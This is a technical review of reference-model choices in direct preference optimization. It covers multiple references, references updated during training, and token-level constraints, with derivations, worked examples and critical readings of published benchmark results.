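The model that gives a response the lowest probability dominates the harmonic mean, so the first reference has almost no effect. A model from another family may give most responses in the dataset a lower probability than the starting model does, and it would then dominate the mean for nearly every pair. This may be why MRPO was so unstable with an unrelated reference.

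Le and colleagues fix the instability by clipping each added reference's log-probability to a range around that of the starting model. With their usual setting, the range is about 5% either way when the two responses have similar log-probabilities. For example, if the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −200, the added reference's log-probability is kept between −210 and −190.

They also set the weights separately for each pair, in proportion to the size of each reference's margin, so a reference that strongly prefers one response gets more weight even if it prefers the wrong one.

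With clipping, the unrelated reference model, Mistral, became more useful than the related one. On a small dataset where DPO ranked 54% of test pairs correctly, adding a Mistral reference to a Llama-2 model raised accuracy to 61%, while adding a fine-tuned version of Llama raised it to 56%. This goes against a simple rule that the reference should be compatible with the model being trained, though clipping keeps the reference close to the starting model.

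Le and colleagues then trained three 7B chat models on UltraFeedback, using the other two as additional reference models for each. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and common sense.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | MRPO with three references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.6 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama-2 | 48.9 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen1.5 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 55.3 |

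The paper gives Llama-2's average before training as 51.0, but the six scores it lists average 48.9. MRPO beat DPO by about 1 point each time. Much of Mistral's gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 53.7% to 60.5%, while its TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points. For the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with a Mistral reference model, the average gain over DPO was only 0.2 points.

Le and colleagues also report higher preference accuracy on all six datasets they tried. That measure is harder to interpret because each method scores pairs with its own implicit reward. MRPO's reward divides the policy's probability by that of the combined reference, while DPO's divides it by that of the starting model, so part of the difference could come from the scoring rather than from the policy.

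### Do several references beat one?

Le and colleagues compared MRPO only with DPO that used the starting model as its reference. They didn't test DPO with the added model as the sole reference, so the gains could come from the added model being a better reference rather than from combining the two models.

Wu and Echarghaoui trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each of seven reference models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. They used 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety. They measured how often the trained policy gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

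They also tried four new ways to set the weights:

- by each reference's average confidence on validation pairs
- by its accuracy on validation pairs
- by its confidence on the previous batch
- by a trial-and-error method that picks one reference per batch and favors those that recently improved validation accuracy.

All four did better than the original weights on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original weights led to invalid gradients within five batches. The previous-batch weights did too, unless each batch used a single reference.

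But ordinary DPO with one reference did even better. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references beat every combination when used alone. On UltraFeedback, the only combination that beat them was a weighted sum of separate DPO losses with weights based on accuracy, and the error bars were wide. The seventh reference, Phi-3-medium, was often confident and wrong, so it dominated the schemes that give more weight to confident references.

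A more accurate reference didn't reliably produce a more accurate policy. The correlation between the two was 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback, where it varied widely between seeds. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that nearly all of the useful signal comes from the preference pairs. They compare the reference's role to ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero to keep them stable, even though their true values aren't expected to be zero.

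The low β is another possible explanation. Wu and Echarghaoui used β = 0.1 with log-probabilities divided by length, which for a 300-token response is roughly equivalent to β = 0.0003 in the standard loss. If two references' margins differ by 0.5 nats per token, a pair's starting weight changes only from 0.50 to 0.51, so most references could hardly have made much difference. They acknowledge that they didn't tune β or the learning rate, and that a larger policy might behave differently.

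Their study also isn't a close replication of MRPO. The MRPO loss they print omits the clipping that Le and colleagues found essential for unrelated references. So the study doesn't rule out a benefit from several references over the best single one, though it's fair to say that nobody has shown one.

### Base model or SFT model?

The evidence on newer models doesn't settle whether the base model or the SFT model makes the better reference. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B from both the base model and an SFT checkpoint. With the default setting, the reference changed along with the starting point, so either could explain any difference between the two runs. A cleaner test would start both runs from the SFT model, use the base model as the reference in one of them, and tune β separately for each. Nobody seems to have published that test,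 or to have repeated Liu and colleagues' swaps on a large recent model.

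## What happens when the reference is updated during training?

Replacing the reference with the partly trained policy weakens the constraint that β is meant to impose. At the optimum, three rounds of DPO at β = 0.1, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, give the same policy as one round at about β = 0.033. Models trained with a moving reference have often beaten models trained with a fixed one, but the published comparisons rarely lower β for the fixed-reference models to match. In two studies that trained on randomly ordered data, updating the reference during training brought no gain.

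### Three rounds at 0.1 equal one at 0.033

Let π_0 be the SFT model. If the first round reaches its optimum for a reward r, the result is

π_1 ∝ π_0 × exp(r/β).

The second round uses π_1 as its reference, so its optimum is π_1 × exp(r/β), or π_0 × exp(2r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. After K rounds,

π_K ∝ π_0 × exp(Kr/β) = π_0 × exp(r/(β/K)),

which is the optimum for β/K against the original model. This extends the earlier formula for Pre-DPO's two runs to any number of rounds.

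Suppose the SFT model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the better response is 7.4 times as likely as the other after one round, 55 times after two and 403 times after three. After the third round, the policy's KL from that round's reference is only 0.01 nats, but its KL from the SFT model is 0.68 nats. Most of the drift can therefore be missing from a training log that only compares the policy with the latest reference.

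Repeated rounds also exaggerate the preferences in the data. If 90% of labelers prefer a response, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 grows by 22 nats per round and reaches 66 nats after three. A single run at β = 0.1 would have an optimal margin of 66 nats only if 99.9% of labelers preferred the response.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation assumes that the model can represent each round's optimum, that training reaches it, and that the reward is the same in every round. In practice, training often stops before the optimum. If a round at β = 0.1 ends with a log-ratio margin of 5 on some pair, the pair's gradient weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.38. Resetting the reference brings it back to 0.5, so three short rounds are more like one run three times as long than like a run at a third of β.

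When the reference is updated very often, margins stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. Training then resembles the β = 0 limit of Kruzhilov's normalized loss, where each extra nat of margin lowers the loss by the same amount. With an Adam-type optimizer, the learning rate and number of steps largely determine how far the policy moves.

If the rounds use different data, they may teach different rewards r_1, …, r_K. The final optimum is then

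π_K ∝ π_0 × exp((r_1 + … + r_K)/β).

Errors that vary between rounds partly cancel in this sum, while errors that recur in every round grow with K. With a fixed reference, the last round's optimum would depend only on r_K.

### How TR-DPO moves the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference within a single run. Their method, trust region DPO (TR-DPO), has two versions. A soft update mixes the weights of the two models after each training step:

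θ_ref ← αθ_policy + (1 − α)θ_ref.

A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

Saturation is a better explanation for why updating the reference helps than the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss and prevents further improvement. The DPO loss has no KL penalty, but a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows. With β = 0.05, a pair with a margin of 40 nats has a gradient weight of 0.12. A hard update resets the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5, and the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses must then widen by another 44 nats to reach an implied probability of 90%.

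Gorbatovski and colleagues also expect updating the reference to reduce overoptimization. The loss flattens as pairs saturate, and they suspect this makes it hard for a policy to recover once it has begun to lower the probability of both responses. This explanation seems doubtful because the gradient's direction on a pair doesn't depend on the reference, so a reset produces larger steps in the direction that lowered those probabilities.

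Their toy experiment does support the predicted effect. It repeats, with 100 seeds, the small-network test by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. Ordinary DPO again moved some probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the chosen one more likely.

### Results with language models

The main chat experiments used Llama-3-8B, with α = 0.8 for soft updates and τ = 32 for hard ones.

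| Model | Reference | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | Fixed | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | Soft updates | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | Hard updates | 27.7 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Fixed | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |

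The gain of more than 9 points for the Base model depends on fixed-reference scores that Gorbatovski and colleagues took from the SimPO paper. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, plain DPO on a Llama-3-8B SFT model scored 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.0% on Arena-Hard. Against that baseline, TR-DPO would gain about 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lose about 2 on Arena-Hard. For the Instruct model, the raw win rate rose much more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers got longer.

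They also trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on the Anthropic dialogues and Reddit summaries, using β = 0.05, α = 0.6 and τ = 512. GPT-4 compared each model's responses to 500 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. TR-DPO won more comparisons than it lost in 8 of 12 cases, but the 12B model lost narrowly on summaries with both kinds of update.

With hard updates, the 6.9B model had one of the better results, winning 49.4% of the summary comparisons and losing 41.0%. This 8-point lead is hard to explain if training lasted only the single epoch listed. At the listed batch size of 128, one epoch of the Reddit data takes about 573 steps, so a reference that changes every 512 steps would change only once, with about 60 steps left and most of the learning-rate decay complete. Chance could account for much of the lead, since its standard error is about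 4 points.

### How often to update

The best update frequency varied widely. The table shows only hard updates. For Pythia-2.8B on the Anthropic dialogues, it gives TR-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO minus its loss rate.

| Steps between updates (τ) | Llama-3-8B Base, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Pythia-2.8B, wins minus losses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.4 | no result |
| 32 | 27.7 | no result |
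| 64 | 24.3 | −21.4 |
| 128 | 21.7 | −0.2 |
| 256 | 20.3 | +6.0 |
| 512 | no result | +7.6 |
| 1,024 | no result | +8.2 |

Llama did best with 14 reference updates in about 478 steps. Pythia did best with one or two in about 1,256 steps, and 19 updates made it much worse than DPO. Elsewhere the paper gives a lead of 3.0 points for Pythia at τ = 512, a reminder that these results are noisy. Values of τ below 16 and an α of 0.9 made training unstable. Other losses were even more fragile. With KTO, a related method that labels single responses as good or bad, the model trained with updates every 64 steps won only 2.6% of comparisons and lost 88%.

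The soft-update results don't quite fit the description of the method. If the policy moves steadily, a reference updated at every step with α = 0.1 stays about nine steps behind. Hard updates every 16 steps give an average lag of 7.5 steps, so the two should perform similarly. But the soft version scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and the hard version 26.4%. The soft updates may have happened less often than the paper describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that mixes the weights only at set intervals.

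### Is TR-DPO more than a smaller beta?

The KL measurements fit the formula surprisingly well. On the Anthropic dialogues, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO at β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL from the SFT model as ordinary DPO at β = 0.01. Updating the reference every 512 steps divides the TR-DPO run into three rounds, and the formula predicts that three rounds at β = 0.03 are equivalent to one at β = 0.01. The match is probably partly luck, since the last round lasted only about 230 steps and none of the rounds is likely to have reached its optimum.

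At this matched KL, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher on average for qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness. Across several values of β, the two methods had similar ratings at low KL, but DPO's ratings fell sooner as KL grew. Both the chosen and the rejected responses kept higher probabilities under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the dataset.

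This is the best evidence that a moving reference has an effect beyond that of a lower β. The ratings come from only 150 prompts, chosen for provocative content, so they are weak evidence about ordinary requests. Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO, which keeps its reference fixed, achieved a better tradeoff than TR-DPO in their comparison.

### Training on the data in stages

Kim and colleagues update the reference between datasets rather than partway through one. They first tested whether a better reference helps by training two Mistral-7B chat models on UltraFeedback with three different references. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness.

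| Reference | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| The SFT model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO | 70.13 | 69.72 |

The 7B reference already trained with DPO worked better than the much larger SOLAR-0-70B. The improvement over the default was 1.3 points for both models. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments with stronger references, some of this improvement could come from copying the reference.

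Their method, stepwise DPO (sDPO), produces such a reference from the SFT model. It splits the preference data into chunks and trains on one at a time, using the model from the previous stage as both the initial policy and the reference. Kim and colleagues put the easiest dataset first, the one on which the initial model ranks the most pairs correctly. They trained a 10.7-billion-parameter SOLAR model on about 12,000 OpenOrca pairs, then on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. After the first stage, the average reference margin on UltraFeedback had risen from −38.6 to −25.1, although the model hadn't yet trained on those pairs.

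The average benchmark score was 69.51 for the SFT model, 72.67 after ordinary DPO on all the data and 74.31 after sDPO. About 70% of the gain over DPO came from TruthfulQA, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly. sDPO also raised the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, from 61.0 to 68.8.

The easy-to-hard order of the data seems to matter more than the moving reference, which probably wasn't the reason for sDPO's gain over ordinary DPO. When Kim and colleagues split the same data randomly, sDPO scored 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO, even though the reference still changed between stages. Training on the datasets in easy-to-hard order while keeping the SFT model as the reference throughout would test whether that order also needs a new reference.

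They also tried restarting the policy from the SFT model at the second stage while keeping the newer reference, which is essentially Pre-DPO's setup. The loss started much higher, so they chose to continue from the trained policy instead.

### Refreshing when drift passes a threshold

In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) copy the policy into the reference when the estimated KL between them exceeds 0.05, whereas a fixed schedule updates the reference whether or not the policy has moved. They check the KL every 100 steps, using an average over the last 100 batches. Training moves through nine groups of preference pairs, ordered by prompt complexity and the difference in quality between the responses.

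With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10 gave Arena-Hard scores of 40.1%, 41.2% and 39.2%. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.8 points, so the evidence that 0.05 is best is weak. Ordinary DPO scored 35.2%. A run that used the same refresh rule but assigned pairs to the groups at random scored 34.5%, and its MT-Bench score of 8.08 was also slightly below DPO's 8.15. As with sDPO, refreshing the reference didn't help without the ordering. Every ordered run in the comparison also refreshed the reference, so the results don't show whether ordering alone would have done as well.

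The trigger may not measure drift properly either. Li and colleagues define the KL over the policy's own responses, but to save computation they estimate it from log-probabilities already computed for the DPO loss, which come from responses in the dataset. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The average log-ratio would then be negative even as the true KL grew, so the estimate would never reach the threshold for refreshing the reference.

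### Fresh data in every round

In iterative DPO, the current policy generates new responses before each round, and a reward model or automatic check ranks them. The model trained in one round usually becomes the reference for the next, so the data and the reference change together. Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training suggests that new data alone can help a lot.

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve math problems by writing code, reading its output and continuing. They ranked solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and left the interpreter's output out of the loss because the model hadn't written it. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma-1.1 model gained 6.4 points on GSM8K, reaching 83.9%, and 5.1 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reaching 51.2%. The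 final model was much worse when the reference stayed at the SFT model throughout training.

This comparison is more direct than most because both versions collect fresh data, but it still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reference. A policy that stays closer to the SFT model also writes different solutions for the next round, so its data may be worse. The moving reference also weakens the total constraint, by a factor of three after three rounds if each round reaches its optimum. Running the fixed version at a third of the β would test whether the weaker constraint accounts for the gap.

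A moving reference may also suit mathematics better than chat. A final-answer check is harder to exploit than a learned judge of quality, so moving far from the SFT model is less risky. Xiong and colleagues note that the check is imperfect, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Merging past models into the reference

If a round teaches the policy something wrong, the next round's reference inherits it. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to limit this by building each new reference as a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. They train the averaging coefficients on preference pairs, with a penalty that discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

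They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds at β = 0.1. The reward model UltraRM-13B ranked the fresh responses, and they then randomly reversed some of the labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The first round is the same for both methods.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 (%) | Iterative DPO, round 2 (%) | Iterative DPO, round 3 (%) | TPMM-DPO, round 2 (%) | TPMM-DPO, round 3 (%) |
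|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO kept improving. With 10% of labels reversed, it peaked in the second round and dropped 1.8 points in the third. That drop could be noise on a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the win rate on prompts from UltraFeedback, a different dataset, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to noise.

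Merging helped most when most of the labels were correct. With half the labels reversed, they contained no information about which response was better, so neither method could learn from them. With 70% reversed, the labels usually favored the worse response, and merging only slowed the decline.

The derivation above suggests one reason merging might help. Suppose the average gives equal weight to every policy so far, including the SFT model, and that averaging weights works like averaging log-probabilities. The optimum is then π_0 × exp(1.5r/β) after two rounds and π_0 × exp(1.83r/β) after three, compared with π_0 × exp(3r/β) after three rounds without merging. Merging therefore keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, equivalent here to a single run at β = 0.055 instead of 0.033.

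This can't be the whole explanation, because equal weights reached only 63.7% in the third round with 10% noise, compared with 68.4% for the learned weights. Fu and Xue also tested rDPO, whose loss corrects for the expected share of reversed labels, and it reached 65.9%. When labeling errors are the main concern, correcting the loss may be simpler than merging models. The comparison includes no iterative run with the SFT model as a fixed reference and no run with a larger β, so it's unclear how much of the benefit depends on merging.

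### Stale references and lost anchors

The argument for updating the reference is that saturated pairs stop contributing to training, even when the policy could still improve on them. A smaller β also delays saturation, but it loosens the constraint explicitly from the start. Updating the reference every τ steps makes the constraint depend on the size of the dataset. At a batch size of 128, τ = 512 gives two updates in an epoch of the Anthropic dialogues and none in an epoch of UltraFeedback.

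The argument against updating the reference is that the loss then no longer refers to the original model. For rewards between −R and R, Song and colleagues' limit on the KL of the exact RLHF solution grows from 2R/β to 2RK/β after K rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats after one round, 60 after three and 300 after fifteen.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT model is harmless if quality improves, but their own benchmark results suggest some harm. Average scores across a wide range of tasks were nearly the same for TR-DPO and DPO, but TR-DPO did worse in seven of eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH. The Llama-3-8B Instruct model, for example, scored 65.2% on their sample of MATH after DPO and 51.6% after TR-DPO with hard updates. In another run, with soft updates at β = 0.01, Pythia began to repeat words.

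Updating the reference lengthened their DPO runs by only about 3% to 4%, though the reference has to stay in memory because its log-probabilities keep changing. Keeping a copy of the SFT model on disk and measuring the policy's KL from it at each checkpoint would also add little overhead. Training could then use a recent reference to keep the gradients large, but stop once the policy reached a chosen KL from the SFT model.

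## Can the constraint be set token by token?

The methods published so far can set the constraint token by token only loosely. Several give each token its own weight in the DPO loss, and most of these reportedly score better than plain DPO on benchmarks. But a weight changes how much a token counts towards the margin, which is different from limiting how far the policy moves on that token. Token-level DPO (TDPO) does add a KL term for each token, but it did no better than plain DPO in two later comparisons. The best evidence for weighting comes from experiments that changed only the token weights.

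### One sum for the whole response

Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the log-ratio in the DPO loss is also a sum:

log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = Σ_t log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)).

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. Every term has weight 1, and β multiplies only their sum.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the chosen response has five tokens.

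| Token | Reference probability (%) | Policy probability (%) | Log-ratio | Weight | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 80 | 82 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| capital | 90 | 90 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| is | 95 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Canberra | 2 | 90 | 3.81 | 3 | 11.42 |
| . | 90 | 88 | −0.02 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| Sum | | | 3.82 | 5 | 11.43 |

The name accounts for over 99% of the log-ratio. A five-token response in which each token had become 2.1 times as likely would have the same log-ratio, and the DPO loss would be the same for either. A single β therefore applies to the whole response, however unevenly the change is spread across its tokens, as with the end-of-sequence token in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

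In the last two columns, the name has a weight of 3 and the other tokens have a weight of 0.5, so the weights still average 1. The total triples even though the policy is the same. A weighted loss and a standard loss with the same β can therefore saturate at very different points.

If the rejected response is "The capital is Sydney." and the chosen response starts with the same three tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens are identical and cancel in the margin. Only the tokens from the first difference onward affect the loss. The shared tokens no longer cancel if a token has a different weight in each response.

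### How TDPO adds a KL term

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, treat writing as a series of decisions. At each position, the policy chooses the next token given the prompt plus the tokens so far (the prefix). The value Q of a token is the total expected reward if the policy writes that token and the reference model finishes the response. V is the average of Q over tokens drawn from the reference model, and the advantage A is Q − V.

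TDPO's objective at each position is to maximize the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The solution is

π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × exp(Q/β)/Z(prefix).

The normalizing constant Z depends on the prefix. Once two responses differ, their prefixes differ too, so the constants no longer cancel as they do in DPO. *CHiP* (2025), which applies the same approach to models that take images as well as text, also points out this problem.

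TDPO avoids the problem because the constant cancels within each advantage. Solving for Q gives β times the log-ratio plus β log Z. The reference's average of that expression is V = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

A = β × log-ratio + β × KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

The Bradley–Terry probability depends on the difference between the two responses' summed advantages, so the loss is

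L = −log σ(β[Δ + S_w − S_l]).

S_w and S_l are the forward KL divergences between the models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses.

These terms reflect changes that a log-ratio does not. Suppose the reference gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the policy gives them 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49. If the dataset response contains the first token, its log-ratio is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any weight, but the forward KL at this position is 1.87 nats.

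The plus sign in front of S_w is awkward, though, because it means that the loss falls as the KL along the chosen response grows. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose a second version, TDPO₂:

L = −log σ(β[Δ − α(S_l − S_w)]).

TDPO₂ treats S_w as a constant when computing the gradient (a stop-gradient). The number α sets the strength of the KL term, and Zeng and colleagues use 0.5 in their main experiments.

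TDPO₂ constrains the policy only along rejected responses. Its KL term is also inside the logistic function, so the term's gradient shrinks as the function saturates for a given pair. The penalty in Song and colleagues' HyPO keeps a constant weight and applies to responses sampled from the policy.

### TDPO's results and two later tests

Zeng and colleagues first repeated the film-review experiment from the original DPO paper. Under DPO, the summed KL grew faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones, while TDPO₂ kept the two closer together. Both versions of TDPO reached a higher reward than DPO at the same KL. But they ran DPO only at β = 0.1, while they tried several values of α for TDPO₂. Setting α to 1 or higher made it harder to raise the reward.

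"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" also reports results for Pythia-2.8B trained on the Anthropic dialogues. An accuracy score based on the chosen test responses rose from 59.4% with DPO to 67.3% with TDPO₂, and the entropy of sampled answers rose from 3.2 to 4.9. GPT-4 also preferred TDPO₂'s answers on MT-Bench.

Later tests on larger chat models don't reproduce TDPO's advantage over DPO. *TGDPO* (2025) reports that TDPO's performance was "very close to that of DPO". *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that TDPO did much worse than DPO. The length-controlled win rate of its Llama-3-8B SFT model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.2% to 12.0% with TDPO₂ and to 22.9% with DPO.

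That second result may have occurred because training hardly changed the model. On Arena-Hard, the TDPO₂ model's answers averaged 1,233 tokens, compared with 1,254 before training and 921 after DPO. Huang and colleagues tried two values of β for TDPO₂ but kept α at 0.5, so a weaker KL term might have worked better.

### Can every position have its own beta?

A more direct approach replaces β with a separate β_t at each position. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, consider each position as its own optimization problem with a token reward r_t and get

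r_t = β_t × log-ratio + β_t log Z_t.

They note that these constants, too, generally don't cancel between the two responses.

However, this difficulty comes from optimizing each token alone, not from varying β. A token also affects the rewards and KL penalties that come later. Let V now stand for the value of an unfinished response if the policy completes it optimally, including those later penalties. Then

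β_t × log-ratio = r_t + V(after the token) − V(before the token).

In the sum over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

r(x, y) = Σ β_t × log-ratio + V(x),

and V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model.

A small example confirms this. The reference model starts a response with A or B equally often. A response that starts with A ends there, while one that starts with B continues with C or D equally often. Only BC earns a reward of 1, and the other responses earn 0. β is 1 at the first position and 0.5 at the second. The table shows the optimal policy.

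| Response | Reward | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Sum weighted by β_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.42 | – | −0.42 |
| BC | 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BD | 0 | 0.30 | −1.43 | −0.42 |

The weighted sums differ by exactly the difference in reward. If each token were optimized alone, the first log-ratio would be zero, because neither A nor B receives any reward by itself. The weighted sums for BC and A would then differ by only 0.28, and the missing 0.72 is the constant at the second position.

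DPO extends exactly to a separate β at each position, provided β_t depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. A weight that simply falls with position, as in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, meets this condition. Weights that depend on later tokens, the other response in the pair or the current policy don't.

### How the papers handle the leftover terms

The newer methods all break that condition, so their losses are approximations. Zhao and colleagues say so in a footnote, and they limit the leftover term by making the weights in each response average 1. *GAW-PO* describes its loss as a "contrastive surrogate" that doesn't follow exactly from an objective with a KL penalty.

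The attention paper instead defines a weighted log-probability for the whole response and repeats the original DPO derivation with it. The one normalizing constant now depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. But the objective still averages over responses from the ordinary policy, and the weighted quantity has the wrong form for a KL divergence. According to the paper's appendix, the exact optimum is intractable.

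The same appendix bounds the distance between the approximate and exact policies in total variation, a measure that can't exceed 1. The bound grows with the largest deviation of a weight from the average. In the data for the paper's instruction-tuned model, the heaviest token in a chosen response typically has about 33 times the average weight. Unless the policy has barely moved, this pushes the bound far above 1, so in practice the bound guarantees nothing.

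*TGDPO* argues that its leftover term doesn't change the direction that improves the objective. This is true for a single pair if the term is constant. But the term acts like the per-pair targets discussed earlier and changes how much each pair counts, so it changes the average direction across a dataset.

### Does a larger weight loosen or tighten the constraint?

In their loss, Zhao and colleagues multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight they call the token's credit, defined as c_t = β/β_t. A smaller β_t means a larger credit, which they interpret as permission to move further from the reference. Huang and colleagues also multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight, but they interpret a larger weight in the opposite way. In their objective, it means a larger KL penalty, so the policy is "strictly constrained" on important tokens.

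The derivation supports Huang and colleagues. The multiplier on a token's log-ratio is β_t = β/c_t, so a credit c_t of 2 should halve the token's contribution, but the Se-DPO loss doubles it.

Training probably behaves more as Zhao and colleagues describe. All the tokens in a pair share one shrinking factor, so a token's gradient stays proportional to its weight for the whole run. If the tokens in the Canberra example could move independently, plain gradient descent would move the one with a weight of 3 six times as far as one with a weight of 0.5. At the exact optimum, the reverse would be true for tokens that add equally to the value of the response. A preference label compares only whole responses, so we can't tell from it which way of dividing the change among tokens is right.

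### Where the weights come from

The methods differ mainly in how they decide which tokens matter. SparsePO, from 2024, learns masks over the tokens' KL contributions during training. A sparse mask sets many of them to zero. This makes SparsePO more similar to TDPO than to methods that only reweight log-ratios. The experiments on Se-DPO, AttentionPO (Huang and colleagues' method) and GAW-PO all omit SparsePO, so they provide no independent check of it.

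OTPO, from 2025, uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. It derives token weights from the distances between the two models' internal representations of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses.

*TGDPO* splits the reinforcement learning problem into one problem per token and uses an existing token-level reward as guidance, so that each token's reward influences how far the policy may move from the reference model on that token. It reports gains over DPO of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The results depend heavily on the source of the token rewards. In one setting, the method scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with rewards from DPO and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO.

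AttentionPO prompts the reference model to pick the better response, then measures how strongly its one-word answer attends to each token. It does this with the two responses in both orders and averages the results. Se-DPO calculates each token's credit from the policy's log-ratios during training. GAW-PO compares gradients before training and reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose effect on the model resembles that of the chosen response.

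The table compares some of the results with DPO. The first four rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the last shows the average score on 11 benchmarks for a 7B OLMo model.

| Method | What sets the weights | Who ran the test | DPO (%) | Method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTPO | Distances between token representations | Huang and colleagues | 49.0 | 51.3 |
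| AttentionPO | Attention during a judgment | Huang and colleagues | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| TGDPO | Token-level reward | Zhao and colleagues | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Se-DPO | Size of the log-ratio and reference entropy | Zhao and colleagues | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| GAW-PO | Gradient similarity | *GAW-PO* | 41.0 | 42.0 |

The two pairs of AlpacaEval rows come from different preference data and evaluation setups, so the pairs aren't comparable with each other. Within each pair, the method the paper introduces has by far the largest gain.

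### Attention weights

AttentionPO's advantage depends on the benchmark. The instruction-tuned model in the table gained 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 52.1% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 54.0%. The SFT model scored 49.7% on Arena-Hard, above DPO's 38.5%, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 1.3 points lower than DPO's.

Swapping weights between the two models gives better evidence that the weights matter. When Huang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model with attention weights from the weaker SFT model, it scored 48.5% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as DPO. With its own weights it scored 60.8%. When the SFT model was trained with weights from the stronger model, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.6% to 27.0% and its Arena-Hard score rose to 58.2%.

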